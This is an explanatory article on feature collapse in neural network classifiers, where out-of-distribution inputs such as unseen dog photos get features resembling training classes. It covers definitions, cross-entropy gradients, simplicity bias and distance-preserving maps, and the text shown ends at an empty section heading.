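# Feature collapse in softmax-trained neural network classifiers

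## What is feature collapse?

Feature collapse is a failure of neural network classifiers in which an input unlike anything in the training data gets nearly the same internal representation as a training example. Suppose a network trained to sort photographs into cats, aeroplanes and trucks is given a photograph of a dog. It has no class for dogs, so any answer it gives will be wrong. Someone could still catch the error if the dog's representation, the list of numbers the network computes just before its final step, looked unusual. If the list is instead close to those for cats, it gives no sign of the error, and the final step, which uses only these numbers, treats the dog as a cat. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, using small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of images in ten classes. The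 dogs' representations overlapped with the cats', and a common detector did barely better than chance at picking out the dogs.

Feature collapse matters for any system that should ask for help when it is unsure. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) give the examples of autonomous cars and medical diagnostics, and write that novel inputs should go to an expert. Such systems need an internal signal that changes when the input is unfamiliar, and feature collapse removes that signal.

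### The parts of a classifier

A classifier of this kind has two parts. The feature extractor, written h, is everything up to the last layer. It takes an image x and returns a vector h(x), the features of x. In a ResNet-18, a widely used image network of eighteen layers, that vector has 512 entries. The last layer is linear: it multiplies the features by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b, which gives one score for each class. These scores are the logits:

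z = W h(x) + b

The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the logits for cat, aeroplane and truck are 4, 0 and 1. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 1 and 2.7, so the probability of "cat" is 54.6/58.3, or 0.94. The largest class probability, here 0.94, is the softmax confidence.

Training adjusts h, W and b together to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The loss is about 0.07 if the photograph in the example shows a cat and about 3.1 if it shows a truck.

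*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), one of the early papers to state the detection problem formally, assumes two distributions of images, P, which produced the training data, and Q, which is some other distribution. Test images come from a mixture of the two, and the task is to decide which distribution each image came from. Images from P are in-distribution (ID) and images from Q are out-of-distribution (OOD). Li and colleagues call the difference between P and Q a semantic shift when a new class appears, as with the dog, and a covariate shift when the class stays the same but its look changes, as when cartoon cats replace photographed ones.

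A network can be uncertain about an image for two reasons, which *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes by whether more data would reduce the uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. It is high for an input unlike those in the training set, and it falls once the network trains on that input. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data, such as a scrawled digit with more than one plausible reading, and more data does not remove it. If a network trained only on cats, aeroplanes and trucks is given a sharp photograph of a dog, the uncertainty is epistemic, because the photograph is unambiguous and training on a few thousand labelled dog photographs would remove the uncertainty. Feature collapse makes epistemic uncertainty harder to measure.

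To find OOD inputs, a detector computes one number for each input, a score, and rejects the input if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. The score may come from the logits, and softmax confidence is the simplest choice. It may also come straight from the features. The Mahalanobis distance is the usual example. From the training features one computes a mean μ_c for each class c and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the features spread in each direction. The squared distance of an input from class c is then

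(h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

and the detector keeps the smallest value over all classes. The Σ⁻¹ in the middle puts distance into units of spread, so that a step in a direction in which the training features hardly vary counts for more than an equal step in a direction in which they vary a lot.

Researchers mostly evaluate detectors with two metrics. The AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen OOD input as more unusual than a randomly chosen ID input. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better, and a detector that cannot separate the two groups at all scores 95%.

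### Two definitions

In the strict sense, feature collapse concerns a pair of inputs. An OOD input x′ collapses onto an ID input x if

h(x′) = h(x)

If h(x′) = h(x), then W h(x′) + b = W h(x) + b, so the two inputs have the same logits, softmax probabilities, Mahalanobis distances, and anything else a detector could compute from the features. To tell them apart, the detector would have to use something other than h(x), such as an earlier layer or the image itself.

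Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, define feature collapse as distinct inputs having identical feature vectors. They give the example of a mouse shown to a network trained on cats and dogs. Partway through the network, the mouse's feature vector is still far from the cat's. By the last layer before the output, the difference has disappeared, and the network labels the mouse a cat.

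In the graded sense, collapse is the degree to which the feature distributions of ID and OOD inputs overlap, and no two feature vectors need to coincide. This overlap limits any detector that uses only features. Let D be the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one region of feature space. Such a detector accepts the inputs whose features fall in some region. If that region contains 95% of the ID inputs, it must contain at least 95% minus D of the OOD inputs. When D is 0.3, the detector therefore accepts at least 65% of the OOD inputs. When D is zero, no such detector can do better than chance.

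Either kind of collapse can occur without the other. One dog image might have exactly the same features as one cat image while all the other dogs are far away, which is strict collapse with almost no overlap. Dogs might instead fill the same region as the cats without a single exact match, which makes detection nearly hopeless even though there is no strict collapse. Two vectors of 512 decimal numbers will hardly ever agree to the last digit, so experiments on real images can almost never show strict collapse, only overlap.

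Some of the stronger statements in the literature hold only under the strict definition. For example, *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu et al., 2022) states that feature collapse makes OOD detection from high-level representations impossible. This follows immediately if an OOD input has exactly the same features as a training example. The claim is too strong if the OOD and ID feature distributions only partly overlap, because some OOD inputs still fall where ID inputs are rare.

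A pass-or-fail test under the graded definition requires a cut-off. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, proposes one. His running example is a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway. The tester picks a quantity that the network should represent, holds back the tenth of the data with the largest values and the tenth with the smallest, and trains the network on the rest. The tester then finds the interval that contains 98% of the training outputs for that quantity. The network passes if at most 2% of the held-back inputs produce outputs inside the interval. The 2% threshold is a choice, and a different application might call for a different one.

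### Where the term comes from

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019) described this effect a year before the term "feature collapse" was used in this sense. It reports that ID and OOD inputs become much harder to separate in the late features of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, and it uses an earlier layer instead.

Later papers correctly credit the term to van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*. Their introduction describes the mapping of "out of distribution data to in distribution feature representations" and calls it feature collapse. That wording fits either definition. A few pages later, they also use the term when several inputs map to the same output, without saying whether any of them is OOD. Their example is a constant function, which is as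 smooth as a function can be but useless for telling inputs apart.

People who cite the 2020 paper tend to leave out two further details. Its model, DUQ, learns a central point for each class in feature space and uses the distance to the nearest one as its uncertainty, so it is not a softmax classifier. The paper's use of collapse to explain a result is also tentative. DUQ detects OOD images less well when trained without a certain penalty, and van Amersfoort and colleagues "suspect" that variation within the classes gives the model an incentive to pull diverse inputs towards the class centres.

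The 2021 paper by much the same group, which has feature collapse in its title, defines the term in two ways. In the introduction, OOD points land close to the features of ID points, while in the method section the two land at the same location. The paper again uses a different model, in which the features feed a Gaussian process, a statistical model that grows less certain with distance from its training data. van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate the effect with two classes drawn as blobs on a plane and a grid of unrelated points around them, one of which is marked with a star. An unconstrained network squeezes the whole plane onto a line, and the star, which began well away from both classes, lands on top of one of them.

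Mukhoti and colleagues apply the idea to ordinary softmax networks. They use "feature collapse" to mean that a feature extractor may map OOD inputs into regions that belong to ID inputs. Their main illustration uses handwritten digits, some of them ambiguous, as the ID data and pictures of clothing as the OOD data. After training, they fit a probability density to the digits' features and compute that density for every test image. In two older network designs, LeNet and VGG-16, the values for clothes and digits overlap, which they attribute to feature collapse. The values separate in a ResNet-18 trained with spectral normalisation, which rescales the weight matrices to limit how far a layer can stretch distances.

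This definition adds a step to the graded one by reducing each image's features to a single number, the density. Two images in different parts of feature space can have the same density. Overlapping densities therefore prove that this detector fails, but they are weaker evidence that the features overlap, because another detector might separate the same features.

### Neural collapse and other collapses

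Neural collapse sounds like the same thing and is not. Papyan and colleagues described it first. It sets in late in training, when the network already classifies the training data almost perfectly and the loss keeps falling. Jimenez and Katzfuss list its four signs:

- the features of each class shrink towards their class mean;
- the class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and spread as far apart as possible;
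- the rows of W line up with the class means;
- the classifier comes to pick whichever class mean is nearest.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) expresses the collapse of variation within each class as Σ_W → 0, where Σ_W is the covariance of the training features around their class means. In the limit, the means of three classes form an equilateral triangle, and the features of every training photograph of a cat lie at the cat corner.

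All four signs describe training data, and none of them determines where the network maps a dog. Even under complete neural collapse, a dog could land in the middle of the triangle, equally far from all three corners. A dog could also land among cats whose features have not shrunk together. The two phenomena may well influence each other, and researchers disagree about whether neural collapse harms or helps detection. Jimenez and Katzfuss's strict definition of feature collapse requires x′ to be OOD. Without that requirement, it would also cover two different training cats under complete neural collapse, because they are distinct inputs with identical features.

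*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) defines dimensional collapse as a reduction in the effective rank of the learned features. For example, the feature vectors may have 512 entries but vary along only a few directions. This can cause feature collapse, as in the drawing with the star, where the network lost the direction that distinguished the star from the class. It does not always do so, because an OOD input can still land in an empty part of the space spanned by the remaining directions.

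Several recent papers use "feature collapse" in senses that differ from that of van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020). In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) identify two types, dimensional collapse and origin collapse, in networks trained with LogitNorm, a variant of cross-entropy that divides the logit vector by its length. In origin collapse, which they also find under plain cross-entropy, OOD features tend to gather near the origin of feature space. This is almost the reverse of a dog being mapped to a cat's features, because ID features lie further out and the length of the feature vector may reveal that an input is OOD. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) defines feature collapse as a single direction dominating the variance of the features, although the title refers to the tight packing of each class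 around its centre.

*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) describes a more closely related problem, "domain feature collapse". The paper considers networks whose training images all come from one domain, such as X-rays, and defines the collapse as I(x_d; z) = 0. Here z is the feature vector, x_d is the information in the image that marks its domain, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. When it is zero, the features contain no information about whether the image was an X-ray. This definition describes what information the features lack, whereas the 2020 definition describes where the OOD inputs end up.

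## Why does cross-entropy training allow unfamiliar inputs to share features with familiar ones?

Papers on feature collapse often conflate two claims. The first is that the loss permits collapse, because a network that never sees dogs in training can reach a low cross-entropy whether or not its features for dogs resemble its features for cats. The second is that training pushes the network towards collapse. Li and colleagues make the first claim when they write that a model trained on trucks and cars does not need to learn what distinguishes a dog. Postels and colleagues make the second, arguing that classifiers can discard much of their input because spurious correlations may improve performance on the training distribution. In their 2020 paper, van Amersfoort and colleagues make both claims, writing that a feature extractor can ignore whatever does not help accuracy and that collapse can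 improve accuracy.

The formula for the cross-entropy loss allows unfamiliar inputs to share features with familiar ones. Whether training also pushes them to do so depends on the optimiser, the architecture and the data, and the evidence for this is more mixed.

### What the loss leaves open

In terms of the logits, the cross-entropy for a training example of class c is

ℓ = −z_c + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

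Its derivative with respect to the logit z_k is p_k − y_k, where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Since z = W h(x) + b, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the features:

∇_h ℓ = Wᵀ(p − y)

Write w_k for row k of W. The entries of p − y add up to zero, so the same gradient is also

Wᵀ(p − y) = Σ_{k≠c} p_k (w_k − w_c)

The cat photograph from the earlier example has rounded probabilities of 0.94 for cat, 0.02 for aeroplane and 0.05 for truck. The gradient is 0.02 times (w_aeroplane − w_cat) plus 0.05 times (w_truck − w_cat). A training step that lowers the loss moves the features in the opposite direction, towards w_cat and away from the other two rows.

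With three classes, these differences span at most two of the 512 directions in a ResNet-18's feature space. Moving the features along any of the other 510 changes all three logits by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The network could use those 510 directions to record anything about the photograph, including details that would distinguish a cat from a dog, but the cross-entropy would be the same whether or not it did.

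The training loss is also an average over training examples only, so h(x′) for a dog photograph x′ appears nowhere in it. Take any trained feature extractor and alter it so that every dog receives the features of some cat, while its output on the training photographs stays the same. The training loss is exactly what it was before. One could instead send every dog to a remote corner of feature space, again at no cost. Cross-entropy cannot rank these two extractors, and that is all the permission claim needs. (The Gaussian-process objective that van Amersfoort and colleagues study in their 2021 paper does contain a term that rewards collapse directly. Cross-entropy has no such term.)

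A classifier does not have to merge its inputs. Invertible networks, whose layers allow exact reconstruction of the input, cannot discard information before the final classification stage, as Postels and colleagues point out. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) uses such a network to change the content of images while keeping every number that reaches the final classifier fixed, which shows how little of the preserved information the classification needs. The paper identifies the cross-entropy objective as a major reason for this insensitivity and proposes a different objective to reduce it.

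The labels don't determine whether a classifier should keep the extra information. Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate this with two input variables, x₁ and x₂, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. The label is the sign of x₁, with an occasional random flip, so the best classifier uses x₁ alone. Given the same training data, the system should flag the input (1, 1000) if x₂ is a medical measurement for which 1000 is alarming, but it is right to ignore x₂ if it is the temperature on a distant planet.

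### Pressure in a linear model

A linear feature extractor, h(x) = Vx, is simple enough to show when training does more than permit collapse. The gradient of the loss with respect to V, for one training input x, is

∇_V ℓ = Wᵀ(p − y) xᵀ

Each row of this matrix is a multiple of x, so gradient descent changes each row of V only by adding multiples of training inputs. If a direction u is perpendicular to every training input x, so that xᵀu = 0, then no gradient step changes Vu, the network's response to u.

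Weight decay does change it. This common addition to training shrinks every weight at each step by a small fraction ηλ, where η is the step size and λ the decay coefficient. After T steps of plain gradient descent,

V_T u = (1 − ηλ)^T V_0 u

The random initial weights V_0 determine the initial response to u, which then fades regardless of the labels. This result does not hold in general for Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient separately and so can move V outside the span of the training inputs.

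A numerical example needs only one feature, h(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with no bias. The logit of the first class is h(x), and the logit of the second is fixed at zero. The two training inputs are (3, 0) in the first class and (−3, 0) in the second. The step size is 0.1, the weight decay is 0.0005, and the loss is averaged over the two examples.

The first weight grows until the pull of the loss balances the pull of the decay:

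3 / (1 + exp(3w₁)) = 0.0005 w₁

The solution is w₁ ≈ 2.58, which gives (3, 0) a logit of 7.75. The second weight receives no gradient from the cross-entropy loss, because x₂ is zero in both training inputs. Weight decay multiplies it by 0.99995 at each step, so if it starts at 0.5, it is about 0.0034 after 100,000 steps. The input (3, 100) then has a logit of 7.75 + 0.34 = 8.09. This input is 100 units from the nearest training input, but its feature changes only as much as it would if x₁ rose from 3 to 3.13.

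The two inputs end up together because the gradient moves them together. In a linear extractor, a training step on x shifts the features of any other input x′ by

−η (x · x′) Wᵀ(p − y)

When features are linear in the input, a gradient step on x moves the features of another input in the same direction as those of x, scaled by the inner product of the two inputs. The inner product of (3, 0) with (3, 100) is 9, the same as its inner product with itself, so each step on (3, 0) moves the features of both inputs by the same amount. The gap between their features depends only on w₂, the weights on the second coordinate, and only weight decay closes it.

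The gap between the logits of (3, 0) and (3, 100) narrows with longer training. After 10,000 steps instead of 100,000, w₂ would still be about 0.3 and the logit of (3, 100) would be near 38, far outside the range the training data produce. Momentum, which adds a running average of past gradients to each step, speeds up the decay about tenfold at its usual setting of 0.9. In this model, only weight decay pushes the two inputs to share features. Without it, w₂ would stay at 0.5. If w₁ started at zero, the logits after 100,000 steps would then be about 11 for (3, 0) and 61 for (3, 100), and a detector that used the feature could easily distinguish them. If w₂ had instead started at −0.5, the logit of (3, 100) would be about −39 and the network would put it in the other class.

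The loss itself pushes the weight on an irrelevant input toward zero when that input varies during training, as x₂ does in the example with the distant planet. Any nonzero weight on x₂ adds noise to the logit, which raises the average loss. Since x₂ is symmetric around zero and independent of the label, and the loss is convex in the weights, the best value of w₂ is exactly zero. Training on a finite sample leaves w₂ slightly off zero, which can still matter for an extreme input. For example, a weight of 0.01 shifts the logit of (1, 1000) by 10.

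An unfamiliar input collapses onto familiar ones only if it is unusual solely in ways the network disregards and resembles the training data in the ways the network uses. The input (0, 100) in the numerical example does not collapse. Its logit of 0.34 is about midway between those of the two training examples, 7.75 and −7.75, so it is easy to detect. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) describes a trained network as a filter that removes everything except the features that distinguish the training classes. Inputs that lack those features tend to produce activations that are weaker than those of the training data or combined in unusual ways. A dog presumably passes through the filter because it shares many of the features that distinguish cats from aeroplanes and trucks.

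### What carries over to deep networks

In a deep network with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, the gradient for a fully connected layer is still the product of a signal from the layers above and the input to that layer. Updates therefore lie in the span of the inputs that the layer receives during training. In a convolutional layer, which applies one small filter at every position of an image, they lie in the span of the patches under the filter. As in the linear model, weight decay shrinks the response to everything outside that span.

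CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, more than enough to cover every direction in the first layer's input space. A photograph of a dog therefore contains no pixel direction missing from the images of cats, aeroplanes and trucks. At this layer, the argument about directions missing from the training data holds only approximately, for directions in which the training images hardly vary. It may matter more in later layers, whose inputs can vary along far fewer directions, but it cannot by itself explain why a dog gets the features of a cat.

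Depth also lets training increase the response to an unseen direction, which cannot happen in the linear extractor. Suppose a hidden unit responds weakly to some direction u because of its random initial weights. If training doubles the unit's outgoing weight because the unit helps to recognise cats, the network's response to u through that unit also doubles. Shared weights have a similar effect. A convolutional filter that learns to detect an edge or a texture from cats will detect it anywhere in an image, including images of things the network has never seen. Training on familiar inputs may therefore make some unfamiliar ones easier to tell apart.

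Other parts of the architecture merge inputs even before training. A ReLU turns both −1 and −5 into 0. Average pooling replaces a block of numbers with their mean, so (1, 3) and (2, 2) both become 2. A whole ResNet-18 continuously maps the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR image to 512 features, and no continuous map from a higher-dimensional space to a lower-dimensional one is one-to-one. Every such network, trained or not, therefore gives some pairs of possible images exactly the same features. It does not follow that any of these pairs consists of a real photo of a dog and one of a cat.

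Separating the effect of training from that of architecture requires comparing a trained network with an untrained one. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) does this with synthetic images that vary in shape, texture and colour. The networks learned to classify one of these properties while the others varied independently of the label. The study then tested how well a decoder could recover each property from the internal layers. In both AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and a ResNet-50, the irrelevant properties were harder to recover after training than in the untrained network. Training had removed this information even though the loss did not require it, which supports the claim that training puts pressure on networks to discard irrelevant information.

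However, decoding stayed above chance, so some of the information survived. In AlexNet, the irrelevant properties were easiest to recover at the last convolutional layer and became harder to recover in later layers. The untrained network showed the same decline, so training is not the only cause. The test also measures only what a decoder can recover about familiar kinds of image. It does not show where unfamiliar images fall in feature space, so it cannot establish collapse in the full sense.

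### Networks that use the easiest feature

Networks also neglect features that predict the label if an easier one is available, a tendency called simplicity bias. When the easier feature predicts the label only in the training data, as when a network recognises cows by the grass behind them, this is usually called shortcut learning. Training can then leave out information that would have helped with the task, so simplicity bias is more direct evidence than the neglect of irrelevant features about which features training pressures a network to learn.

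The factor p − y in the gradient accounts for part of the effect. Once an easy feature has brought the probability of the correct class close to one, p − y is close to zero and little gradient remains for other features, an effect called gradient starvation. For example, if the linear model's training inputs are changed to (3, 0.3) and (−3, −0.3), both coordinates predict the label perfectly, but the second is ten times weaker. With the same weight decay, the weights settle in proportion to the inputs, and the second coordinate contributes about 0.08 of a total logit of 7.76. If the first coordinate is absent during training, the second reaches a logit of 3.8 by itself, about fifty times as much.

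Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested how far image networks neglect a harder feature when an easier one is enough. Each image showed either a handwritten 0 above a CIFAR-10 car or a handwritten 1 above a CIFAR-10 truck. Either half is enough to tell the two classes apart, but the digits are much easier to distinguish. They trained four standard architectures, including a ResNet-50, on 50,000 of these images, and all four classified the data perfectly. Replacing the vehicle half with one chosen at random, regardless of class, hardly changed the logits. When they randomised the digits instead, the logits no longer had any relation to the label. The vehicles were learnable, since GoogLeNet, one of the four architectures, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

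A second experiment by Shah and colleagues is harder to explain as a result of minimising the loss. They gave fully connected networks one coordinate that predicts the label with a single threshold but is right only 95% of the time. The remaining coordinates predict the label perfectly, but the two classes alternate in seven bands along each of them, so a classifier needs several thresholds. Networks trained on the banded coordinates alone reached 100% test accuracy. With the noisy coordinate included, they reached about 95%, and randomising that coordinate reduced their accuracy to chance. The networks were capable of a better solution, but training did not find it, even after a search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay.

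They also prove a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer, trained on data with one linear coordinate, one three-band coordinate and noise. After training, the weights on the linear coordinate are roughly √d times larger than those on the three-band coordinate, where d is the number of input coordinates. The weights on the three-band coordinate barely change from their initial values, much like the second weight in the linear example without decay. The proof uses the hinge loss, which is zero once an example is on the correct side by a sufficient margin, so simplicity bias is not limited to cross-entropy.

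If a network does not use the lower half of an image, an unfamiliar object there should not change its logits. Shah and colleagues draw this conclusion and warn that detectors based on logits or softmax probabilities may therefore fail. This is an extrapolation, because the replacement halves in their experiment still showed cars and trucks. They also measured logits, not features, and the features might differ in directions that the last layer does not use.

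In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) repeated the experiment with a small four-layer network trained on the same stacked images. Swapping the digits produced nearly 100% error, while swapping the vehicles had almost no effect. Muon, a newer optimiser that gives relatively more weight to less prominent features, did no better. Yunis then trained a series of networks, each time blocking the weight directions that had been most prominent in the earlier ones. Later networks relied on the vehicles, and swapping these produced errors above 60%. Training error was near zero in every round, although error on new images rose. A network can therefore fit the same training data with or without using the vehicles, and ordinary training finds the solution that doesn't use them.

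Yunis also trained a linear classifier to tell cars from trucks using the middle layers of five networks. It was 65% accurate for networks from early in the series and 69% for later ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The absolute figures are probably too high, as Yunis notes, because the classifier was large. Still, they suggest that a network can retain information about the vehicles that its predictions don't use. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) likewise finds that complex features keep some predictive power in its experiments, where the simple features are informative only for certain subgroups. It also cites earlier work that recovered the neglected features by retraining just the last layer. A detector that uses the features directly may therefore catch unfamiliar inputs that one based on logits misses.

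Most of this evidence comes from artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that nobody has a general and rigorous definition of a feature, and that features are easier to identify when the experimenter has put them there. Natural photographs mix easy and hard cues, and ignoring one half of the image entirely is probably an extreme case. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) comes closer to ordinary image tasks. It separates images into low-frequency components, which carry coarse patterns, and high-frequency components, which carry fine detail. In tasks that depend on texture, networks learned from a few low-frequency components even though the many high-frequency ones predicted the label better. The networks could learn from fine detail when the training set had no competing low-frequency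 cues.

More training data can change which feature a network uses. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. A solution p has a fixed cost L(p), the number of bits needed to describe it, and an extra cost D(p) for every training example that it predicts imperfectly. With N examples the total is

L(p) + N · D(p)

A complex solution becomes cheaper than a simple one once N exceeds

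N* = (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex)

If the complex solution takes 2,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per example, the theory predicts that the network will switch to it at 20,000 examples. Marty and colleagues tested the prediction on coloured handwritten digits with a small watermark at the edge. The digit's shape, its colour and the watermark all helped to predict the label, and they varied how reliable each cue was and how many watermarks there were. Across settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. This is slightly weaker evidence for the theory than the correlation suggests, because they estimated each solution's description length from how quickly a network learns it. The networks also moved gradually from one feature to another, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

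For the classifier of cats, aeroplanes and trucks, a feature that only separates dogs from cats does not reduce the loss on any training example. The denominator of N* is therefore zero, and no number of training photographs is enough for the network to learn that feature. The network will learn to tell dogs from cats only if a feature that helps with its own three classes also separates the two.

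## How do distances between inputs differ from distances between features?

A photograph of a dog differs from a photograph of a cat in most of its pixels, but cross-entropy does not require any of that difference to reach the features. Several methods for preventing feature collapse therefore try to tie distances between features to distances between inputs. Ideally, every pair of inputs x and x′ would satisfy

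K_L d(x, x′) ≤ d(h(x), h(x′)) ≤ K_U d(x, x′)

where K_L and K_U are fixed positive numbers and d is a distance. A map with this property is bi-Lipschitz. For images, d is usually the Euclidean distance: subtract one image from the other pixel by pixel, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. The same formula gives the distance between two feature vectors.

### What the inequality guarantees

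The lower bound rules out strict collapse, because two different inputs are a positive distance apart and so their features must be too. The upper bound limits how far the features can move when the input changes. If K_U is 2, changing an image by 0.01 moves its features by at most 0.02. Mukhoti and colleagues call these two properties sensitivity and smoothness, and warn that a network without smoothness may generalise poorly and lose robustness.

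The constants K_U and K_L mean little by themselves, because multiplying every feature by 1,000 multiplies both by 1,000 without changing how distances compare. Their ratio, K_U/K_L, matters more. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, describe it as the distortion of the map.

Suppose a detector scores each input by the distance from its features to the nearest training features. A familiar test image lies within a distance r of some training image, so its score is at most K_U r. An unfamiliar image lies at least D from every training image, so its score is at least K_L D. The inequality guarantees that the unfamiliar image gets the higher score only if

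D > (K_U / K_L) r

With K_L = 0.5 and K_U = 2, the inequality guarantees that the unfamiliar image is farther from the training images in feature space only if it is more than four times as far from them in pixels as the familiar one. If the two are about equally far away in pixels, the inequality doesn't determine which is farther in feature space.

A bi-Lipschitz map is always invertible, as Kinoshita and Toyoizumi point out, but an invertible map can still be of little use to a detector. The map from (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, 0.0001x₂) never merges two inputs, yet it shrinks a distance of 100 in the second coordinate to 0.01. It is also hard to check how a trained network changes distances. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi note that estimating its bi-Lipschitz constants is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every network.

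The starred point in the 2021 paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues shows the lower bound failing. When the unconstrained network squeezed the plane onto a line, it shrank the distance between the star and one of the two blobs to almost nothing. In another panel of the same figure, a network with spectral normalisation and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, keeps the relative distances between the points.

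Squeezing both classes onto a line need not reduce accuracy, because a threshold can still separate them. As in the linear model, an unfamiliar point maps to the same place as a class only if it differs from that class solely in the direction the network has dropped.

The figure illustrates the geometry well, but it is poor evidence about softmax classifiers because van Amersfoort and colleagues trained the network with the Gaussian-process objective, which rewards collapse directly.

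### Why some images must merge

In the two-blob example, a different network could keep the plane intact, but an image classifier that outputs fewer numbers than it receives cannot keep its input space intact. The Wide ResNet in the 2021 paper, for example, reduces the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR image to 640 features. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that no function from a higher-dimensional space to a lower-dimensional one is bi-Lipschitz.

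If h were bi-Lipschitz, the lower bound would make it one-to-one and the upper bound would make it continuous. Appending 2,432 zeros to every feature vector makes h a map from 3,072 numbers to 3,072 numbers. By Brouwer's 1911 theorem on the invariance of domain, a continuous one-to-one map between spaces of equal dimension sends open regions to open regions. A region is open if each of its points is the center of some small ball that lies entirely inside the region. The padded feature vectors cannot form an open region, because changing any appended zero, even slightly, gives a vector outside the set. So h cannot be bi-Lipschitz.

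Smith and colleagues, who do not claim that the mathematics is new, object that earlier papers justified their methods by a property that those papers' networks could not have. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the downsampling steps in their network, which reduce an image's resolution, are not bi-Lipschitz.

The argument works for any open region, however small. Among all the images within a tiny distance of one cat photograph, at least two must have identical features, which is harmless because both show the same cat. Another classical result, the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, implies that some images that are far apart also share their features. If pixel values may be any real numbers, then for any image x and any distance r, there is a change v of length r such that x + v and x − v have identical features. But we can't tell from either theorem what the images with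 identical features look like, and they may well look like noise.

Smith and colleagues also describe how to construct such pairs. Near any image, a small change t alters the features by approximately J t, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the 640 features with respect to the 3,072 pixel values. At least 2,432 independent directions satisfy J t = 0, and a step of length ε in one of them changes the features by an amount proportional to ε². After n such steps that do not cancel out, the image has moved a distance of order nε, while the features have moved by at most about nε². Over a path of length 10, steps of 0.1 change the features by an amount of order 1, and steps of 0.001 change them by an amount of order 0.01.

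Computing J at every step takes too much computation for a large network, so the practical version of the method takes random steps and removes from each the part that would change the distance from the original features. It found pairs of images that are far apart in pixels but close in features, though only by searching for them.

### Which images merge?

Distances between features differ from distances between inputs partly because of downsampling. ResNets usually reduce resolution with strided convolutions, which give the same result as ordinary convolutions followed by discarding some of the pixels. Keeping every second pixel of the row 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 gives 1, 1, 1, 1, which is also the result for a row of eight ones, so fine stripes become identical to a plain surface. A coarser pattern, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, becomes 1, 1, 0, 0 and stays distinguishable from both.

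Smith and colleagues conclude that two images merge at such a step only if they differ solely in detail too fine for the new resolution. They analyze one channel (one of the parallel grids of numbers inside the network) at a time, but a trained network can combine pixels across channels before the step, which might preserve some of the fine detail. They also checked pairs of real images from three datasets, including CIFAR-10, and suggest that collapse is rare among natural images. But they tested each network only on images from the dataset it was trained on, so the check provides little evidence about OOD inputs.

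The dimension argument applies only to open regions of input space, and realistic images may not fill one. Almost every setting of the 3,072 pixel values looks like static. If realistic images lie on a set with far fewer dimensions, a map to 640 features could give each one a different feature vector.

How well a map preserves distances depends on which information it keeps, not only on how many features it produces. For example, the points (cos t, sin t, t) lie in three-dimensional space but form a one-dimensional curve, shaped like a spiral staircase. If the map keeps only the height t, the inequality still holds for all points on the curve, with K_L ≈ 0.71 and K_U = 1. Keeping the first two coordinates instead gives more features but does worse, because each point then has the same features as the points one full turn above and below it.

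Hassler Whitney proved that a smooth set of d dimensions can be mapped into a space of 2d + 1 dimensions without merging any points. So 640 features are enough to keep realistic images distinct if those images form a smooth set of at most 319 dimensions. That set would have to include the training classes, the dogs, and any other images the network might be given. The theorem only establishes that a suitable map exists, and minimizing cross-entropy does not specifically push training toward one.

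### The trouble with pixel distance

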